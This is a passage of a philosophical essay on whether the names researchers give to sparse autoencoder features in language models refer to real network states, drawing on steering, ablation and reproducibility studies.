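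Finally, a feature may respond to a property of the input that usually accompanies the one its label names. A feature labeled "deception" might respond to formal language with many denials rather than to deception. That language would then be a cause of the feature's activity, but it is outside the network.

### Circular labels and independent checks

The usual evidence for a label cannot rule out such a mix-up. If researchers choose the label "deception" after reading a feature's most activating texts, then cite those texts as proof that the feature responds to deception, their argument is circular. *Case Study*, a web page that judges SAE features by the standards of several sciences, calls this confirmation without corroboration. To corroborate the label, a different method, such as analysing the network's weights or intervening, would have to predict the concept before anyone looks at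 the activations. Researchers could also check whether a second SAE, trained from a different random start, finds the same feature, and whether the feature stays inactive for related things such as sarcasm and fiction.

Checking a feature's label against new examples helps somewhat. The extra passages that Templeton and colleagues checked for the Golden Gate Bridge feature could have contradicted its label, and those that activated the feature more weakly partly did. But if deception and formal denials always occur together in the collection of texts, more passages from it will fit both labels equally well, so someone has to write texts that contain one without the other.

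Ma and colleagues did this for "reasoning features". Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and they use many words such as "wait" and "therefore" when they do. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers picked the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. In the fourteen main combinations, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

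The researchers put the remaining features through a harder test using a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected and wrote counterexamples in up to ten rounds. Some were texts without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half of its earlier maximum. Others were paraphrases that preserved the reasoning but left the activation below a twentieth of that maximum. The researchers analysed 248 features this way, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features.

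Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might favour verbal cues, and a small calculation illustrates their reason. Suppose that reasoning adds 1 unit along a "wait" direction, plus a part that varies from text to text, typically by about 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts have about the same total size. If all these directions are in the dictionary and at right angles to each other, a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ makes it optimal to shrink every value by 0.2 and set anything smaller to zero. The SAE then keeps 0.8 of the cue, but only about 1% of the squared size of the varying part. A language model could therefore have a rich internal state for reasoning, of which an SAE captures little besides the "wait" cue.

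So the label "reasoning" was wrong for these features, although many of them may still cause something. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could involve many features acting together. Their test is also strict, because it assumes that a genuine reasoning feature would not respond strongly to text without reasoning. Perhaps a state can represent reasoning and still sometimes respond in error to text that contains none.

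### The disjunction problem

Neuroscientists have reported single neurons that respond to pictures of the actress Halle Berry. If such a neuron also responds to an impersonator, it might represent Berry and have responded in error, or it might represent "Halle Berry or an impersonator" and have responded correctly. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding between these interpretations the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, argues that most interpretability research ignores it. If a network state that usually responds to horses sometimes responds to a cow at night, a researcher who studies only activations will conclude that the state is polysemantic, but it might instead have one meaning and occasionally be wrong.

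Correlations alone cannot fix what a feature's name refers to, because they show only that a state carries information, as the ripples do in Millière and Buckner's pond example. Information in this sense is always true, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out, but a representation can be false. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer can malfunction, because only it has the function of representing temperature.

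One popular solution, which Ruth Millikan developed in detail, derives meaning from functions of this kind. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but that isn't part of its function because it didn't help them survive. By analogy, a direction in a network represents horses if training shaped it to respond to horses, even if it sometimes responds to cows. Researchers would then have to study training as well as the finished network to find out what a direction represents.

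A commenter on the dialogue proposes judging what a neuron means by the predictions that follow its activation. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and their horse neuron activates. If they then expect brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, "a horse or a cow at night" fairly describes what the neuron means, but if they confidently expect a flashlight to reveal a horse, they have made a mistake.

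For a language model, the two answers may often agree. Suppose a state becomes active for both Berry and her impersonator, and raises the probability of sentences about Berry's films. This lowers the training loss on articles about Berry and raises it on articles about the impersonator. Training would then have kept the state because it helps on articles about Berry, and its activity for the impersonator is an error. If the state only raises the probability of phrases that suit both women, such as "posed for photographs", there is no reason to say that it refers to Berry alone rather than to either woman. Both answers require evidence about what the state does, and the inputs that activate it cannot provide that evidence.

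Some philosophers would avoid the problem by not requiring that a representational state could in principle misrepresent. Harding includes this requirement because misrepresentation is supposed to explain a system's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria but drops this one, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

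A feature's name can refer before anyone settles what the feature represents. Suppose two researchers have found a state in a middle layer that makes a model write about Halle Berry's films. One thinks it represents Berry, and the other thinks it represents Berry or an impersonator. If "the Halle Berry feature" names the state with that effect, both are referring to the same state, even if one is wrong about what it represents, much as Franklin and Ampère disagreed about electricity. An error about the effect would be more serious, because the name refers to nothing if no state in that layer makes the model write about the films. If the name instead means "whatever state represents Halle Berry and nobody else", it may refer to nothing even when the researchers are right about the effect.

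### Atoms, wholes and causal chains

How much a name should include also depends on what features are. On one view, they are atoms of meaning from which a model builds everything else. The state for "king" might combine features for "masculine", "royal" and "leader". The success of SAEs seems to support this view, because SAEs rebuild activations by adding up features that people can often understand.

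Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, replies that rebuilding something from pieces does not make the pieces units of meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be identical and could be used to rebuild many words, but a column has no meaning. SAE features are easier to interpret than columns, so Grindrod looks at some real ones. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the word "growing" mainly activated four features of a small model. One responded to forms of "grow", another to the ending "-ing", a third to words that predict "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs involving the body. The feature for "grow" already contains nearly all of the word's meaning, so the others are not parts a model could build it from. A random sample from a larger model included features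 for salt, roofs and air conditioning systems, which do not look like basic ingredients of meaning either.

The strong feature hypothesis, a bolder version of the atomic view, holds that everything a network represents has its own direction with a simple meaning. A long enough list of features would then describe the whole computation. Smith, whom Grindrod cites, objected in 2024 that some SAE features may be composites of others. Experiments on whether features divide further therefore concern whether a name picks out one thing. Another reason for doubt is that a direction might count how often the network has repeated some internal step. Such a direction would have a definite job, but nobody could understand it from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

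A network may also have knowledge or aims that no internal state represents, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program might prefer one move to another because a search through thousands of positions scored it higher, with no internal state that represents the reason. If a model's deception arises this way, "the deception feature" names no single state, even though the model deceives and a complete account of its computation would explain why.

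Grindrod favours holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. In a language model's activation space, words with similar meanings are close together, and so are features with similar meanings, such as those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on the same level as words, in one large network of similarities. One difficulty is that there are infinitely many directions between any two features. Grindrod replies that most of them mean nothing, since we would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. Rhee similarly rejects "referential atomism", the view that reference links one isolated word to one isolated thing, and thinks reference depends on a whole pattern of use, inference and correction.

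Both discuss what a model's words and states mean, so holism does not prevent a researcher's term from referring to one of those states. But if holism is right, a list of separate labels looks unreliable, because a feature's meaning would depend on relations that its activating examples do not show.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, define a feature's meaning by its place in a causal chain from prompt to output. They trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M and followed grammatical number from one feature to the next. In "the men in the park", features for a plural noun lead to features for a plural subject and then to features that produce a plural verb. Removing the plural features from "men" makes the model continue with "is" instead of "are". Removing the corresponding singular features has less effect, which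 suggests that the model marks plurals and uses the singular by default. Only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb, although someone who looked only at activating examples could reasonably label them all "plural noun".

This view fits best with using a feature's name for a role, and it makes what the name refers to depend on the effect being studied. The features that don't affect the verb might still help the model choose between "it" and "they" later in the text. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that a network need not have one correct division into parts, because different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. "The plural feature" could then refer to one state in a study of verbs and to another in a study of pronouns, and both could be real causes.

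## What steering and ablation show about features

In 1983, the philosopher Ian Hacking described an experiment that had convinced him that electrons are real. Physicists at Stanford were looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. To cancel the charge on a small metal sphere, they sprayed it with electrons and positrons (the electron's positive counterparts), which changed how the sphere behaved. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real". According to *Manipulative success and the unreal* (Gelfert, 2003), Hacking thought that physicists had once believed in electrons because electrons explained things, but no longer needed that reason because they now used electrons to change other parts of nature.

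Hacking was writing about physics, but we can restate his argument for features:

1. Researchers can change a feature's value and thereby produce particular effects on a model's output.
2. Anything people can use systematically to produce effects is real.
3. Therefore, the feature is real.

Even if this argument works, it shows only that the network has some state with those effects. The state's label might still be wrong. Gelfert compares the case to "Jack the Ripper". If drugs in the water supply had driven several Londoners to commit one murder each, the name would have referred to nobody, although the murders were real. Similarly, an experimenter may produce an effect repeatedly without knowing whether one kind of thing causes it or many.

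Gelfert's main counterexamples are quasi-particles, which physicists can manipulate but which he regards as collective effects of other particles. A familiar one is the "hole" in a semiconductor, a place where an electron is missing. Engineers move holes around in transistors as if they were positively charged particles. Someone who accepts that coarse states can be causes may reply that the hole is a real cause too. But it is still not a positively charged particle, so the example shows that we can manipulate something successfully while misdescribing it.

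Some philosophers have used Hacking's argument to defend the reality of representations in the brain. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that the manipulations they cite depend on theory in a way that Hacking's argument doesn't allow. An electrode can measure a neuron's voltage directly, but the neuron's activity counts as a representation only if it has a content and a suitable role in behaviour. Similarly, researchers need very little theory to change a number inside a network, but much more to say that they have changed the model's representation of deception.

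Reviewing Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* in the London Review of Books, Hilary Putnam suspected that Hacking had no argument for realism, only an observation about what convinces people. The same doubt could apply to steering, which can convince people that a feature is real without showing that it is.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They also raised a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model, which had previously advised just walking, now advised walking across a bridge.

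Their experiments with computer code were more demanding. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. When the researchers gave the model code with a misspelled variable and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model ignored the mistake and gave the answer the correct code would have produced. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code without the misspelling, although this result depended on the prompt's details.

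Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers gave the model code that calls a multiplication function on 1 and 2, and raised the addition feature to five times its maximum. The model output 3 instead of 2, along with a statement that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

The researchers had labelled these features by looking at texts that activated them, but they raised the bridge and transport features on prompts that did not activate them. The effects still matched the labels. More activating examples could not have provided this independent check. It is good evidence that these directions can affect the output in roughly the way their names suggest. It doesn't show how common such features are, since the researchers chose examples that were easy to interpret or especially interesting.

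### Features for known and unknown entities

A language model asked about a basketball player who does not exist may respond that it doesn't know or make something up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that affect which of these it does. They collected names of players, films, cities and songs, and asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

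For each SAE feature, the researchers calculated how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. They chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four entity types. The resulting "unknown entity" feature was active on the invented song title "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known entity" feature was active on "Yellow Submarine".

The SAEs came from the base version of each model, which had not been trained to chat. The researchers tested the features on the chat version, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Raising the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson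 Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers also changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. If $W$ is a matrix of weights that writes to the model's internal state and $d$ is the direction, with length 1, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\mathsf{T}} d$$

Ablation subtracts the component of each row of $W$ along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Refusals then fell sharply. This result is stronger evidence about the model's ordinary operation than steering alone, because strong steering can affect a model even along a direction it never normally uses, but removing an unused direction should make little difference.

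Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the route from the feature to the answer. Some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) normally collect facts from an entity's name. Raising the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity, and raising the known-entity feature made them attend more. The researchers used features to study other parts of the network, which is closer to what Hacking had in mind than steering a feature just to see what it does.

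### When "coffee" means "coff"

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of the Claude 3 Sonnet work on Llama 3.1 8B. It used a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with labels written by a language model. In layer 18, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Raising its activation changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and lowering it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

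Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff" in general, including in "coffin". The researchers reduced its activation and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as about Morocco also responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected those words too.

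Ronge and colleagues use a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben to judge whether a feature matches a human concept. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would stop the network from solving addition problems it could solve before.

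The layer 18 feature does well on this test. The layer 29 feature passes as a feature for the letters "coff", so it appears to be a real cause that was mislabeled. Taken literally, the test might even count it as representing coffee, because neither part covers what should happen when the topic is something else. We therefore also need to check that a feature is inactive when its concept is absent, and that steering it does not affect other topics.

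The labels were also a poor guide to the differences between related features. Five features in layer 18 had coffee in their labels, and the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. One of the five, labeled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

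The effects of steering depended on the layer and the strength of the intervention. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers tended to have little effect. Steering with a feature for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model mention coffee at strength 5, but at strengths 6 and 8 it mentioned tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. Raising a feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength the researchers tried.

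These are individual examples, and the researchers say they lacked the resources for a representative survey. Some of the odd results may have little to do with the feature. A language model samples its words partly at random, so steering it slightly in almost any direction might turn baseball into soccer. Repeating each prompt many times, with and without steering, would show whether the tennis feature made soccer more likely. But the examples do show that one successful demonstration is weak evidence of what the same feature will do at another steering strength, or what a feature with the same label will do in another layer.

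### A replication with the wrong kind of success

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for Ferrando's pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. Given one known and one unknown entity, the best single feature's activation ranked them correctly 81% of the time. But steering that feature had no effect on refusal calibration, meaning how well the model's refusals match what it doesn't know.

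This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals, and a feature could make a model refuse every question without making it better at judging which ones it can answer. They had also found weaker effects in larger models. Still, although the feature could distinguish known from unknown entities, it did not provide a way to control how well the model uses that distinction.

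Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of removing 200 random features. When another language model graded the answers, the share of wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 8% to zero. The 200 features clearly had a causal effect, but removing them mostly made the model confabulate, so they were not the calibration mechanism they seemed to be from the first statistic.

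### Readable features are not always useful ones

The examples so far may be unrepresentative. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability and steering on a larger scale, using 90 SAEs of five types that they trained on three language models. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had another model give a steered response up to two points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, then took the harmonic mean of the three scores.

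The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.30. If we ignore ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers then selected features that strongly changed the model's confidence about its next word. These features were much better for steering, but among them the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

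A feature can have a causal effect and still get a low steering score. Because the score is a harmonic mean, a response that expresses the concept perfectly but is unreadable scores zero. Wang and colleagues measured something closer to usefulness than to causation. Their result still counts against using a good label as evidence that a feature will have the effect its label suggests.

Features can also affect more than their labels mention. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences while controlling their sentiment, tense, subject area and voice (active or passive). They found that most SAE features tracked only one of these concepts, though each concept was spread over many features. This might suggest that steering a feature would change one concept at a time.

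To find out, they raised the most influential feature for each concept to five times its maximum and measured the effect on all the concepts near the model's output. Their selectivity score divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the others. The average score for a standard SAE in Gemma 2 2B was 0.25. A feature with that score has a combined effect on the other concepts four times as large as its effect on its own. The best feature scored 1.16, so its side effects were still nearly as large as its intended effect.

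Each feature that Mueller and colleagues steered changed several things, but when they steered two together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. A side effect may therefore come from the feature itself, which may have several effects besides the one it was named for, rather than from accidentally moving a neighbouring feature. The sentences they used were much simpler than ordinary text, so it is unclear how large the side effects would be elsewhere.

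### States that no input produces

Setting a feature to ten times its highest recorded value puts a network into a state that the recorded inputs never produced. Even at lower strengths, steering can combine features that never occur together, or keep a feature active on every word when it is normally active on a few. Ablation can also produce such a state by removing one feature and leaving others that always accompany it.

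A strong push also weakens everything else. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's existing internal state. Suppose that the existing state has length 1 and the addition has length 2, at a right angle to it. The combined length is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$$

The next layer rescales its input to a standard size, which shrinks the original content to 1/2.24, or 45%, of its former strength. In effect, steering turns one feature up and all the others down. The researchers also steered with ten random features at the same strength, to separate the effect of this direction from that of a large disturbance. Raising the unknown-entity feature increased refusals, while raising the known-entity feature reduced them. General disruption would be unlikely to have these opposite effects.

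A more subtle problem can arise even at ordinary strengths. Imagine a network whose input $a$ is 0 or 1, with three internal units:

$$u = a \qquad v = 0 \qquad w = a \qquad \text{output} = w + 2v$$

The network passes the input $a$ to the output through $w$. The direction $u$ also carries $a$ but doesn't affect the output, while $v$ can affect the output but is 0 in all normal runs. The output is $w + 2v$. Suppose researchers looking for a direction that carries $a$ choose the diagonal between $u$ and $v$. They copy the position along this diagonal from a run with $a = 1$ into a run with $a = 0$. This sets both $u$ and $v$ to 0.5, so the output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, as if the input had been 1. Copying in the opposite direction sets $v$ to −0.5 and changes the output from 1 to 0. Removing the diagonal component when $a = 1$ has the same result, so ablation also fails to show that the network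 normally uses $w$ instead of the diagonal.

The diagonal, which combines $u$ and $v$, passes every test, but the network never uses it on ordinary inputs. Copying the diagonal changes the output because $u$ varies with the input and $v$ affects the output, though neither does both. Copying $u$ or $v$ alone would reveal the problem, because neither copy would change the output.

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described such cases in 2023 as an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that the definition was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions. They attributed the examples found in real models to the way Makelov and his colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Part of the disagreement depends on whether we want to control the output or identify what normally causes it. The diagonal in the small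 network is a good way to control the output. But if "the $a$ feature" means the state that normally carries $a$ to the output, the name refers to $w$, not to the diagonal that the researchers steered.

One way to reduce the risk is to make edits that resemble real states. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, decides who receives the drink in sentences about Mary and John. For each name, they averaged the activations over sentences in which that person was the recipient, and subtracted the average over all sentences:

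$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{average}(\text{activations} \mid \text{recipient is Mary}) - \text{average}(\text{activations})$$

Makelov and colleagues could replace Mary with John by subtracting Mary's vector and adding John's. Both vectors come from ordinary sentences, so the edited state should be close to one that a sentence about John would produce. Edits made with some SAEs trained on sentences of this kind worked about as well as edits made with these purpose-built vectors. This is encouraging, because the SAEs were trained without information about which names mattered. But the researchers could set this standard only because earlier work had identified the circuit for the task, which is rarely the case.

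### Could the features be due to chance?

When researchers search thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. If they test 32,768 features unrelated to a concept and accept any match that would occur by chance one time in twenty, they should expect about 1,600 false discoveries.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that automated methods rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network responds differently to "bridge" and "salt", so an SAE can find directions for the two words. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to use a feature. Steering is better evidence that it has, since a random network has no learned tendency to write about bridges that steering could strengthen.

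Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the property under study. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, made a knockoff of each, and trained a classifier to use all 1,024 to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Each feature's score was the weight the classifier gave it minus the weight it gave the knockoff:

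$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a feature is irrelevant, its knockoff should do better about half the time. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries, and 129 of the 512 passed.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature for place names could be genuine without predicting whether a reviewer liked a film. The method also assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for SAE features because they are usually zero. It tests only whether features are associated with the labels, so it can suggest candidates for steering or ablation but cannot replace either.

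### Using features without trusting their names

Ronge and colleagues conclude that, for safety, what a feature represents matters less than what happens when someone changes it and how reliably we can predict the effect. They compare features to medicines, which regulators approve based on trials in varied groups of patients, even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. On this view, features can be useful whether or not their names refer to anything.

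Drug trials are a good comparison, but they still depend on reference, because doctors have to know that the pills they prescribe contain the substance that was tested. A serial number identifies a feature in the same way, so researchers can record what feature 30028 in layer 29 does at each steering strength without deciding whether it is about coffee.

Researchers would still need labels to search a dictionary of millions of features, but only to suggest which ones to try. For example, someone who wanted to stop a model from talking about coffee might start with every feature labelled "references to coffee". Suppressing those features could stop the model from using the word "coffin" without stopping it from recommending an espresso. They would find this out before using the features if they tested them on a wide enough variety of prompts.

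## Whether a feature's name picks out one thing

A serial number such as 31164353 belongs to one dictionary from one training run. If Templeton and colleagues had trained the same SAE again from a different random start, the entry with that number would have been something else, and the new dictionary might have had no close match for the old entry. This suggests an argument against treating features' names as names for parts of a network:

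1. Researchers can analyse one network in several ways that are equally good by their own standards but yield different features.
2. If the analyses are equally good, nothing about the network makes one set of features the right one.
3. A name taken from one analysis therefore has no single referent in the network.

The argument threatens only names for units of the network's own computation. Once researchers write down a direction in a particular layer, "that direction" refers to it whatever other analyses find. The second premise is open to doubt, since weak tests could make two analyses look equally good when one is better.

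### Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field raised a similar problem about physics in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). In special relativity, two quantities could claim the name "mass". A body's proper mass (or rest mass) $m_0$ is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass grows with its speed $v$:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Newton's followers believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, and also that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. Proper mass fits only the first belief, and relativistic mass fits only the second. Field concluded that no fact settles which of the two quantities the Newtonians' word "mass" referred to. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it "partially refers" to both. A sentence containing "mass" is then true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise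 neither. On this view, "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true, but "a body's mass never depends on its speed" is neither true nor false.

At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 km/s, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton could not have told them apart. Rivat's restriction to the range where a theory is accurate does not seem to help, because both quantities exist at low speeds.

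Some physicists think rest mass is the better candidate. According to the physicist Matt Strassler, rest mass is unambiguous, whereas relativistic mass does not always measure how hard a body is to accelerate. At 60% of the speed of light, a body's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its rest mass, but it resists a push along its direction of motion as if its mass were 1.95 times its rest mass. nLab's *Mass*, an entry in an online physics and mathematics wiki, treats the choice of which quantity to call "mass" as somewhat arbitrary. Even if rest mass is the more useful concept today, that does not show that Newton was referring to it.

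### The same data from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Since the order of a dictionary is arbitrary, they paired the entries of two dictionaries with an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

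Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for the small model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In a set of nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so even "shared" features can point in noticeably different directions. But such a match is very unlikely to be accidental, because in a space of 768 dimensions, like Pythia's, the closest of 32,000 random directions to a given one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

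Features without a partner were harder to interpret on average, but some had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. The nearest feature in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to short strings of characters inside words.

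Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with a sparsity penalty like the one Templeton and colleagues used than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features a model truly uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. About 52% of the features in a dictionary were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random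 weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic labels could still score well. Stability therefore seems to reflect something GPT-2 learned.

Unstable features may come from dictionaries that describe the same region of activation space along different axes. Suppose that part of a network's state varies in three dimensions, and one dictionary describes it with three directions at right angles. A second dictionary might use these directions instead, written in terms of the first three:

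$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \qquad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

No direction in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so under Paulo and Belrose's rule, none would count as shared. Yet both dictionaries can describe the same states. For example, a state with values 1, 2 and 3 in the first has values 1, 3 and 2 in the second.

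Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

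### Different training data

The training text also affects which features an SAE finds. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia 2.8B from different random starts. Paired SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on text generated by Pythia itself, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. The researchers suspected that text unlike anything a model has learned makes its SAEs less reliable. But self-generated text did no better than ordinary web text, and for Llama 3.1 8B the shared fraction was only about 10% with either.

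The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE, but only 2% of its features matched the reference SAE's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

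This supports the first premise of the argument, since two dictionaries can perform nearly equally well at their training task while sharing almost no features. However, agreement was still rising with more data, so the small-data dictionaries may have been unfinished versions of the large one rather than alternatives to it.

### Features that split and combine

Dictionaries of different sizes also differ in how finely they divide features. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. "The base64 feature" could therefore refer to one broad feature in the first dictionary or a group of narrower ones in the second.

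Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary of any size gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible members. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added entry improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. In the 1,536-entry dictionary, 657 entries had no close counterpart in the 768-entry one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the entries they do have can still refer correctly.

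The more serious problem is that larger dictionaries may combine features. Suppose every input shows one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe each input using two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for every combination, needs only one per input. Training rewards sparsity, so a large SAE may learn "blue square" and have no entry for "blue", even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

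Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

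These parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The Einstein feature might also be a single unit that resembles the features for science and Germany because the topics are related. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Many explanations of one small network

Interventions, like reconstruction, can fail to single out one analysis of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that could each do the whole task alone, and the researchers could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They also searched the network for places where either of two candidate algorithms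 might be implemented, and found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

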